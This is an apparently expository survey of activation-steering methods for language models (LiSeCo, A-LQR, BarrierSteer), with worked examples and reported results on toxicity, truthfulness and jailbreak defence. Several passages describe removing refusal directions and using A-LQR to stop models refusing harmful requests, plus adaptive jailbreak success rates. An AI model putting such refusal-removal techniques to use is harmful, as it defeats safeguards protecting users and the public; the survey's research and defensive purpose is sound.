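Suppose toxic texts have an average activation of (1, 1) and harmless texts (−1, −1), with equal numbers of each. Within each class, the two entries are independent, with variances 1 and 4. Then Δμ = (2, 2) and W = (2, 0.5), because the second entry is noisier and a good probe gives it less weight. The average toxic activation has a logit of 2.5. For α = 0.076, the correction must lower this logit to −2.5.

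| Measure | Correction | Corrected activation | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| M = I (LiSeCo) | (−2.35, −0.59) | (−1.35, 0.41) | 2.43 |
| M = Σ⁻¹ | (−2, −2) | (−1, −1) | 2.83 |
| M = Σ | (−2.46, −0.15) | (−1.46, 0.85) | 2.47 |

All three corrected activations get the same probe score. With M = Σ⁻¹, the correction moves the activation to the average harmless activation. If the model's output depends on the second entry, this correction has 3.4 times the effect of LiSeCo's, though it is only 17% longer.

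The last row reverses the weighting and penalizes changes more in directions where activations vary a lot. COAST, a method from *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026), does something similar while turning the activation towards a given steering direction and keeping its length fixed. According to *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), it weights the change by a matrix Σ estimated from the second moment of reference activations. The reasoning is that many other features may depend on the directions in which activations are usually large. This argument is as sensible as the one for Σ⁻¹ but supports the opposite weighting. COAST starts from a steering direction and not from a probe, so the numbers in the table don't apply to it. Vogels and colleagues use the standard-deviation measure, known as Mahalanobis distance, only to set how strongly to push in a fixed direction.

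Any direction v with W·v > 0 is the shortest way to change the logit under some measure of length. The matrix vvᵀ/(W·v) + I − WWᵀ/‖W‖² maps W to v, and its inverse M defines such a measure. Calling a correction "minimal" therefore says little about its direction until someone justifies the measure. The guarantee holds for all of these measures, so it gives no basis for choosing one.

*FishBack* measures the size of a correction by how much it changes the model's output, and minimises that change. With an ordinary probe, this can go badly wrong. In the two-entry example at the start, changing the first entry has no effect on the output, so a correction to that entry has size zero. The "smallest" correction would therefore be the useless one. *FishBack* excludes such cases by requiring that the direction for reading the concept have no component that leaves the output unchanged.

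The formula with Δμ is easy to use because it needs only W and Δμ, but its corrections are longer than LiSeCo's. With the cosines that Sadeghi and Becker measured, they would have to be about 2 to 4 times as long to reach the same probe score. A correction along Δμ also changes every feature that differs on average between the classes, whether or not the model uses it. This is probably why it works more often, since those features are likely to include whatever the output depends on, but it can also change the topic or style if those differed between the classes in the training texts.

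### Matching averages

The difference in means also appears under ordinary Euclidean length if the goal is to match the class means instead of keeping the probe's score in range. Singh (2025), in *Theoretical and Empirical Advances in Steering Neural Language Models*, looked for the affine map that gives one class's activations the same mean as the other's while changing them as little as possible in average squared length. The solution adds the difference between the two means to every activation of the first class.

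The proof uses the fact that the average squared length of a set of changes is never less than the squared length of their average. The constraint fixes the average change, so the average squared length is smallest when every change equals that average.

LiSeCo and Singh's map therefore both make the smallest change in the same sense, but under different constraints. LiSeCo puts one existing probe's score in the safe range for each activation. Singh's map makes the class averages equal, and by an earlier theorem that Singh cites, no linear classifier can then distinguish the two classes better than a constant guess. After LiSeCo's correction, a newly trained probe might still detect the concept, which in the two-entry example it could do using only the second entry.

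Within the toxic class, the map is fixed steering and has the same drawbacks. Singh also derived a version that matches the covariance. For a single entry, it multiplies the distance from the old mean by the ratio of the new standard deviation to the old one and adds the new mean, so it is a straight line like those AcT fits. For whole activations, it also accounts for how the entries vary together.

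On GPT-2 large, adding the difference in means at the last layer lowered the probability of toxic text from 0.25 to 0.16, and also matching the covariance lowered it to 0.09. The fluency score, where lower is better, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with the first method and 30.7 with the second. DExperts, an older method that adjusts the next-token probabilities directly, reached 0.02 with a fluency score of 27.2, so the map was not the best method even though it is optimal in the least-squares sense.

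### A probe for when, the difference in means for how

A user can combine the two directions. Sadeghi and Becker used a probe to decide when to steer and a difference-in-means vector as the steering direction. They asked models 4,000 factual questions and steered them towards "unknown", which makes them say "I don't know" more often. This helps with what they call uncertain errors, where a model gives different wrong answers to the same question, but it can also suppress correct answers. The table shows the increase in abstentions in percentage points.

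| | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors, steering every question | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Correct answers, steering every question | 7 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Uncertain errors, steering only flagged questions | 29 | 25 | 17 |
| Correct answers, steering only flagged questions | 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Before the experiment, the researchers decided that the combination would succeed if it kept at least 80% of the benefit with no more than half the harm. Only Qwen passed. This criterion seems too strict, because a user could also reduce the harm by steering every question more weakly. At equal harm, steering with the probe converted more uncertain errors than steering without it on all three models: 29 points against 25 on Llama, 25 against 12 on Qwen, and 17 against 15 on Gemma.

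However, the probe was not clearly the best way to choose the questions. Choosing them by the model's uncertainty about its first token met the criterion on Llama but failed on the other two models. The strength relative to the activation's length was the same for all flagged questions. The formula with Δμ would also use the probe to set the strength.

### One behaviour, several directions

LiSeCo limits a single weighted sum at each layer, which may not be enough if a behaviour has more than one internal cause. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested this for refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They counted a set of directions as sufficient only if adding them made the model refuse harmless requests, removing them stopped it from refusing, and the text stayed coherent in both cases.

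Removing one direction was enough to stop refusals of harmful requests. Directions from different extraction methods worked about equally well, so there was no unique "refusal direction" for a probe to find. But when the instructions told the model to refuse everything, removing even five directions was not enough. Llama kept refusing, while Qwen refused less but often became incoherent. Removing the directions for harmful requests also did little to stop these refusals.

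The two kinds of refusal can look the same in the text. A probe trained on harmful and harmless requests might therefore control one kind and barely affect the other, even when every score is in the permitted range. The study covers only two small models, with 50 prompts in each setting, but refusal is one of the behaviours for which steering is supposed to work best.

### Recovery during generation

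A correction can also affect the text at first and then lose its effect. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards topics unrelated to the user's question. Llama-3.3-70B, steered towards the topic of body positions, began to write about standing and sitting when asked how to calculate a probability. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation, although the steering was still active.

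Such successful restarts occurred in 3.8% of the large model's responses and in less than 1% for four smaller models. None of the 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart. Instructing the large model to stop and get back on track when it went off-topic raised the share of its responses with a restart, successful or not, from 7.4% to 31.7%.

The restart seems to be mainly a reaction to the text. When the researchers gave the unsteered model an off-topic beginning, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did. The improvement after the restart is harder to explain this way. It was about twice as large when the steered model continued from its own restarts as when it continued from on-topic text of the same length. On-topic words in the context therefore account for only about half of the improvement.

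Under LiSeCo, a model might therefore return to disallowed content through parts of the activation that the probe does not measure, while its score stays in the permitted range at every token. How often that happens is unknown. The study used strong pushes that made answers visibly bad, so the model had obvious mistakes to correct. A small correction towards politeness would be less noticeable. The counts also include only explicit restarts, so they miss cases where the model drifts back without one.

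### Directions that do change the output

Some probe directions clearly control the text. LiSeCo switched nearly all of Llama's and Mistral's continuations to Spanish, and lower thresholds made texts less negative. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, probe directions also seemed to work better for sentiment than for truthfulness. At λ = τ, the probe's direction had 76% to 100% of the effect of Δμ. But this fell to 22% to 54% when they used the same texts for probing and steering, so part of the stronger result came from their choice of texts.

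Cheng and Amo Alonso argue that LiSeCo can be used to test whether a model uses a concept, by measuring the extent to which permitted scores lead to permitted text. This is a good use of LiSeCo, but it means that the method has to be tested on each concept and model before anyone trusts it.

A check that takes less compute may help rule out poor candidate directions. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that adding the difference in means works when a concept is already easy to separate through the model's output projection, and fails when the concept is present in the activations but not aligned with the output. Liu's case fits this pattern. In a test of this kind, the direction separated the classes with 58.6% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for the trained probe.

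The steering test also needs a random direction as a baseline, which LiSeCo's toxicity tests lacked. In Sadeghi and Becker's abstention experiment, the difference-in-means direction turned 30% of Qwen's uncertain errors into abstentions, while a random push with the same side effect turned 9%. Almost a third of the apparent success on that model therefore required no knowledge of the concept.

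## Corrections that account for later layers or curved boundaries

LiSeCo's guarantee is exact because the method corrects each layer separately and the allowed region has a flat boundary. However, treating layers separately can make the corrections larger than necessary, and a flat boundary may fit the concept badly. Two methods from 2026 each drop one of these simplifications, and both lose the exact guarantee.

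### The cost of correcting each layer separately

Take the toy model from the derivation of LiSeCo again, with one-entry activations and a second layer that triples its input, but set the limit after the second layer to 0 instead of 2. The activation after the first layer is x₁ = 1, which is already allowed. The next activation is

x₂ = 3(x₁ + θ₁),

and x₂ + θ₂ may be at most 0. LiSeCo adds nothing at the first layer, so the second layer produces 3 and LiSeCo has to add −3. The sum of squared corrections is 9.

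If we plan both corrections together, the condition is 3(1 + θ₁) + θ₂ ≤ 0, or

3θ₁ + θ₂ ≤ −3.

The allowed pairs (θ₁, θ₂) again form a half-space, with weights (3, 1), so LiSeCo's formula gives the shortest pair, −(3/10)·(3, 1) = (−0.9, −0.3). The sum of squares is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9, a tenth of the value under LiSeCo.

If the second layer multiplies its input by a instead of 3, correcting the layers separately makes the total squared size of the corrections 1 + a² times as large as planning them together. The total is twice as large when the second layer passes its input on unchanged (a = 1) and almost the same when a is close to 0.

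Planning relies on a prediction about the next layer, which needn't be perfect. If the layer doubled its input instead of tripling it, x₂ would be 0.2 after the early correction, and a final correction of −0.2 would still meet the limit. A method could therefore plan ahead and still enforce LiSeCo's exact limit as a last step, but the planning method described next doesn't.

### How Activation-LQR plans ahead

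Skifstad and colleagues presented Activation-LQR (A-LQR) at ICML 2026. It adapts the linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller from 1960 that computes the sequence of corrections that minimizes a quadratic objective when every step of a system is linear.

Since transformer layers are nonlinear, A-LQR replaces each with a linear approximation. This uses the layer's Jacobian A_t, a d × d matrix that records how much each output entry changes when each input entry changes slightly. Skifstad and colleagues compute it once per layer, at the average activation of texts with the desired behaviour. If δ_t is the difference between the activation and its target, then approximately

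δ_(t+1) = A_t δ_t + θ_t.

A-LQR computes θ_t from the activation x_t but adds it one layer later, to x_(t+1). The total cost is

δ_Tᵀ Q_T δ_T + Σ (δ_tᵀ Q_t δ_t + θ_tᵀ R_t θ_t),

where the sum runs over all layers before the last. The matrices Q_t penalise missing the target and the matrices R_t penalise large corrections. Both have to be tuned by experiment.

The solution works backwards from the last layer. Let S_t be the matrix for which δᵀS_tδ is the lowest possible cost from layer t onwards, starting from a deviation δ. At the end only the final penalty is left, so S_T = Q_T. At an earlier layer, the best θ minimises its own cost plus the cost of the deviation it passes on:

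θᵀR_tθ + (A_tδ + θ)ᵀ S_(t+1) (A_tδ + θ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = −K_tδ, with

K_t = (S_(t+1) + R_t)⁻¹ S_(t+1) A_t,

S_t = Q_t + A_tᵀ S_(t+1) (A_t − K_t).

In the toy model, suppose the cost is θ₁² + θ₂² plus q times the square of the final value. The recursion then gives:

| q | θ₁ | θ₂ | Final value | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.82 | −0.27 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| 9 | −0.89 | −0.30 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
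| Very large | −0.90 | −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

For very large q, this is the joint optimum described above. For any finite q, the final value stays slightly above 0 because the last bit of improvement would add more to the objective than it removes.

### A target instead of a limit

The target comes from the difference in means at each layer. Let μ_t be the length of this difference and v_t the vector of length 1 in the same direction, pointing from undesired to desired texts. Skifstad and colleagues call v_t·x_t the feature strength and set its target to λμ_t, with one λ for all layers. The nearest activation with the target strength is

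x_t + (λμ_t − v_t·x_t) v_t,

which is LiSeCo's formula with weights of length 1 and a fixed value in place of a limit. A-LQR uses the difference from this point as δ_t, so the correction becomes

θ_t = (λμ_t − v_t·x_t) K_t v_t.

The term in brackets is the feedback, which A-LQR measures again at each layer for each new token. K_t and v_t are both fixed before generation starts, so the vector K_t v_t is too. A-LQR therefore pushes in one fixed direction per layer, like LiSeCo, but its direction accounts for how later layers will change the push. Skifstad and colleagues list the memory needed to store the matrices K_t as a limitation, though storing only the products K_t v_t should be enough for a fixed set of features.

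A-LQR corrects any activation that is off its target, whereas LiSeCo does nothing within a safe range. A-LQR even pushes an activation that is already past the target back towards the undesired side. Suppose the toy model's first activation is −1 instead of 1. Without corrections, the final value would be −3, well within the limit, so LiSeCo would do nothing. The controller in the last row of the table would add 0.9 and then 0.3, raising the final value to 0. A high target makes such backward pushes rare, but A-LQR then pushes nearly every token, including those in harmless texts.

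A-LQR also doesn't reach its target exactly, because its objective trades accuracy against the size of the corrections and its linear approximation has errors. It therefore doesn't keep activations in a half-space.

### The bound on tracking error

Skifstad and colleagues do prove a bound on how far the activation can stray. Let m_t be the average activation of the desired texts at layer t, and let δ_t now be x_t − m_t. Then

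‖δ_t‖ ≤ ‖Φ_(t,1)‖ ‖δ_1‖ + Σ_(i<t) ‖Φ_(t,i+1)‖ (‖ε_i‖ + ½L_i‖δ_i‖²),

where Φ_(t,j) is the product of the matrices A − K for layers j to t − 1, and the identity if j = t. It describes how much of a deviation at layer j is left at layer t. The vector ε_i is there because averages don't follow the model's dynamics: feeding the average activation of one layer into the next doesn't produce that layer's average. L_i limits the layer's curvature.

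The theorem assumes that

- each layer is twice continuously differentiable;
- the error of the linear approximation is at most ½L_i‖δ‖² near the average activation, and the deviations stay in that neighbourhood;
- the controller responds to the whole deviation, θ_t = −K_tδ_t.

Suppose activations have one entry, and A − K = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and L = 0.2 at every layer. If the first deviation is 1, the bounds at the next three layers are 0.70, 0.50 and 0.37, and later bounds settle at about 0.21. They stay above zero because each layer adds a new error of 0.1. If the first deviation is 6, the next bound is 6.7 and the bounds keep growing. The theorem is useful only if the activation starts close enough to the average and the controller shrinks deviations faster than the curvature adds to them.

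The third assumption doesn't match the method. A-LQR responds only to the gap along v_t, whereas the theorem's controller also corrects all other differences from the average harmless text, including differences in topic. For the same reason, the recursion's optimality doesn't carry over exactly to A-LQR's rule.

A corollary bounds the error in feature strength, but its proof requires the average activation to have exactly the target strength at every layer. A single λ will rarely meet this condition. If desired and undesired texts average 5 and 3 at one layer, and 8 and 4 at the next, λ would have to be 2.5 at the first and 2 at the second.

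In ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the measured error stayed below the bound at every layer. Skifstad and colleagues estimated each L_i from the largest curvature in sampled runs, so this is a consistency check, not independent evidence for the guarantee.

### How linear are the layers?

A-LQR reuses the same Jacobians for every prompt, which makes sense only if a layer's Jacobians are similar across activations. To test this, Skifstad and colleagues computed 50 Jacobians per layer on Gemma-2-2B and compared their strongest output directions, using a score of 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in between. For prompts about a single concept, such as clouds, it was around 0.5 in the intermediate layers. Three other models gave similar results.

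This is moderate evidence at best. The intermediate layers, where the scores were lowest, are also where steering usually works best. The score also ignores input directions, which are essential for planning a correction. Suppose one Jacobian copies the first input entry to the first output entry, and another copies the second input entry to that same output entry. Their score is 1, although changing the first input entry affects the output of only one of them.

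### Toxicity and truthfulness

The steering results are more convincing evidence. Skifstad and colleagues built a second controller, S-PID, which follows the same targets as A-LQR but does not model later layers. It bases its corrections on the current gap from the target, the accumulated gap and the change in the gap. The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations, followed by perplexity.

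| Model | No steering | S-PID | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.40 / 8.9 | 0.04 / 192.0 | 0.04 / 11.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 / 9.0 | 0.80 / 11.7 | 0.18 / 12.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40 / 9.0 | 0.66 / 375.9 | 0.12 / 22.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 / 6.7 | 0.66 / 8.1 | 0.12 / 8.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.26 / 8.3 | 0.20 / 8.8 | 0.14 / 9.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 / 8.3 | 0.60 / 8.2 | 0.12 / 9.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72 / 8.6 | 0.28 / 8.9 | 0.22 / 8.8 |
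| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64 / 7.7 | 2.32 / 6.7 | 1.12 / 7.9 |

A-LQR matched or beat S-PID at reducing toxicity on all eight models, and on two small ones it avoided the collapse in fluency that S-PID caused. Planning therefore seems to help, though on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-32B the differences are within the variation between runs. However, A-LQR raised perplexity by 37% on Gemma-2-2B. AcT didn't raise perplexity at all on that model, but it left somewhat more texts toxic.

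The truthfulness score, measured on questions about common misconceptions, was the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. A-LQR raised it from 46% to 64% on Llama-3-8B and from 55% to 85% on Qwen-2.5-32B. However, the Qwen model's accuracy on the MMLU exam fell from 83% to 75%, the kind of damage one would expect from a method that never abstains.

Skifstad and colleagues also used A-LQR to stop models from refusing harmful requests. Gemma-2-9B normally refused all 104 test requests. Under A-LQR it refused none, but a classifier judged only 14% of its answers to be harmful. The others avoided the request without openly refusing. When A-LQR also corrected the activations of all earlier tokens, the share of harmful answers rose to 77%. Correcting only the last token therefore stopped the model from openly refusing, but usually did not make it comply. LiSeCo also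 leaves the prompt's activations uncorrected, so it could have the same problem.

### BarrierSteer: a learned, curved boundary

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) introduced BarrierSteer in *Barrier Steering*. It corrects only the twentieth layer, without accounting for later ones, but its allowed region can have almost any shape.

The region consists of all activations with B(x) ≥ 0, where B is a small neural network with one output. Training penalizes negative values of B on safe activations and values above a small negative margin on unsafe ones. The labels come from a classifier that judges finished answers, and every token's activation in an unsafe answer counts as unsafe. This labels some harmless words as dangerous, but it also makes an early token's label depend on the text after it. B can therefore learn to predict whether an answer will become unsafe, which is an advantage over LiSeCo's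 probes.

The correction comes from control barrier functions, which engineers use to keep robots and vehicles within safe limits. The method limits how quickly B may fall as the system approaches the boundary, and requires B to rise if the system is already outside.

BarrierSteer treats the move from one token's activation to the next as motion. Let x be the current token's activation and y the preceding token's at the same layer. If B(x) ≥ 0, BarrierSteer does nothing. Otherwise it looks for the shortest θ with

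∇B(x)·(x + θ − y) ≥ −γB(x),

where the gradient ∇B(x) points in the direction in which B rises fastest and γ > 0 sets the strength. This condition is linear in θ, so the solution has the same form as LiSeCo's:

θ = ((−γB(x) − ∇B(x)·(x − y))/‖∇B(x)‖²) ∇B(x).

If the numerator is negative, the activation is already improving fast enough, so θ = 0. BarrierSteer takes at most one such step per generated token.

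The preceding token matters more than one might expect. If B is linear, a nonzero correction moves the score to exactly B(y) − γB(x). For a current score of −3, this gives:

| Preceding score | New score, γ = 0.01 | New score, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.03 | 5 |
| −3 | −2.97 | 0 |
| −5 | −3 (no correction) | −2 |

LiSeCo would move the score to 0 in all three cases. With a small γ, BarrierSteer mostly undoes any drop in the score since the last token. It can move the activation well past the boundary if the previous token was safe, but hardly moves it if the previous token was just as unsafe. So even with a flat boundary, BarrierSteer doesn't generally make the smallest correction that reaches the allowed region.

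### Why a curved boundary loses exactness

A curved boundary adds another error. Suppose B(x) = 1 − ‖x‖², so that the allowed region is a disc of radius 1, and x = (2, 0). Let γ = 1 and let the preceding activation be at the same point, which reduces BarrierSteer's condition to an ordinary linear approximation,

B(x) + ∇B(x)·θ ≥ 0.

Here B(x) = −3 and ∇B(x) = (−4, 0), so

θ = (3/16)·(−4, 0) = (−0.75, 0).

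The corrected activation is (1.25, 0). The linear approximation predicts B = 0 there, but the true value is 1 − 1.5625 = −0.5625, so the activation is still outside. Repeating the step would change the first coordinate to 1.025 and then to about 1.0003, so the activation gets closer each time but never gets inside.

The shortfall of 0.5625 equals the squared length of the correction. If the second derivative of B has magnitude at most M along the step, the corrected B can fall short by up to ½M‖θ‖², which grows with the square of the correction's length. A user who knew M could aim further inside the safe region to compensate, but M is hard to bound tightly for a neural network.

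The step can also go too far. If the allowed region is everything outside the disc, with B(x) = ‖x‖² − 1, the step moves an activation from (0.5, 0) to (1.25, 0), although (1, 0) would have been enough. At the centre of the disc, the gradient is zero, so the formula gives no direction.

LiSeCo has no such error because it inverts the curved sigmoid before computing the correction, and the resulting logit is an exactly linear function of the activation. In the earlier worked example with α = 0.1, using a linear approximation to the score instead would have lowered the logit by about 134 rather than 7.2, because the sigmoid is almost flat at such high scores.

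### What BarrierSteer guarantees

Tran and colleagues prove that their correction satisfies the condition on γ. They conclude that an activation inside the region stays inside, and that for one outside, each step multiplies the violation −B by at most e^(−γ). For γ = 0.01, this guarantees a reduction of only about 1% per token.

The conclusion needs B to be continuously differentiable, which the chosen network ensures. It also assumes that around each step the activation changes smoothly (locally Lipschitz, meaning that nearby states change at similar rates) and that the difference between consecutive tokens' activations approximates this change well. That approximation is doubtful because the next activation depends on which token the model outputs, and different tokens can lead to very different activations. BarrierSteer also does nothing inside the region, so it can't stop the next token's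 activation from jumping across the boundary.

Tran and colleagues acknowledge that a single step may not reach the safe region and that B may not capture what makes a text safe. LiSeCo's correction does reach its safe region, but its probe may also fail to capture what makes a text safe.

### Results against jailbreaks

Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They trained the networks on 320 harmful behaviours and tested them on 80 others. The closest earlier method in their comparison was SaP, which learns flat constraints in a separate feature space and enforces them by gradient descent. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The first three columns give averages over nine standard attack methods, and the last two cover an adaptive attack that optimises its prompts against the defended model.

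| Model | No defence | SaP | BarrierSteer | Adaptive, no defence | Adaptive, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 70 | 53 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 23.9 | 0.8 | 74 | 20 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 72 | 2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 62 | 25 |

BarrierSteer stopped nearly all of the standard attacks, which its training data had included with other behaviours. The adaptive attack was not in the training data and still succeeded more than half the time on Gemma, where results also varied widely between runs. Generating one set of answers took 39 seconds with BarrierSteer, compared with 35 without steering and 102 with SaP.

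Refusals of harmless requests rose by at most 4 percentage points. Accuracy on school mathematics problems barely changed for three models but fell from 25% to 13% for Qwen2-1.5B. That model's accuracy was also 13% at a tenth of the strength and with SaP, so the cause may be in the test setup that the two methods share.

The right strength, γ, is hard to choose. The paper gives γ = 0.01 for these results, but according to its appendix, all models except Qwen2-1.5B used γ = 0.1. On Ministral, the adaptive attack succeeded 61% of the time at 0.01, compared with 20% at 0.1. At 0.2, Ministral refused 68% of harmless requests and solved only 10% of the mathematics problems, down from 63% at 0.1.

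### Would a flat boundary have been enough?

No published experiment seems to compare A-LQR or BarrierSteer directly with LiSeCo. The nearest substitute is a test in which Tran and colleagues replaced their neural networks with linear probes. They trained 14 barriers for Qwen2-1.5B, one for each category of harm, and combined them into a single function,

B(x) = −(1/κ) ln Σ_k e^(−κB_k(x)).

This is never higher than the lowest individual score, so all 14 conditions hold whenever B(x) ≥ 0. They also tried combining the barriers by solving for all conditions at once or by using only the two most violated ones.

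| Rule for combining | Harmful answers, neural networks | Harmful answers, linear probes |
|---|---|---|
| Single function, κ = 0.01 | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| All conditions at once | 1.8% | 8.9% |
| Two most violated | 10.6% | 12.4% |

Without steering, 22.8% of answers were harmful. Curved boundaries reduced this rate more than linear probes did under every rule, but under the first rule, linear probes achieved about 91% of the curved boundaries' reduction. The choice of rule mattered at least as much as the shape of the boundary.

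The first rule probably works well partly because it makes larger corrections. If all 14 barriers give the same score, the combined score is lower than that score by ln(14)/0.01, or 264, which makes the activation look far more unsafe and leads to a larger correction. With κ = 5, the combined score is only 0.5 lower, and 9.0% of answers from the neural version were harmful. Tran and colleagues did not report how useful the answers remained in this experiment, so it's unclear whether the larger corrections made them less useful.

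Unlike LiSeCo's corrections, the linear version's depend on the preceding token and apply at only one layer. A fair comparison would train LiSeCo on the same data, choose each method's strength on separate prompts, and measure harmful answers at equal rates of unnecessary refusal.
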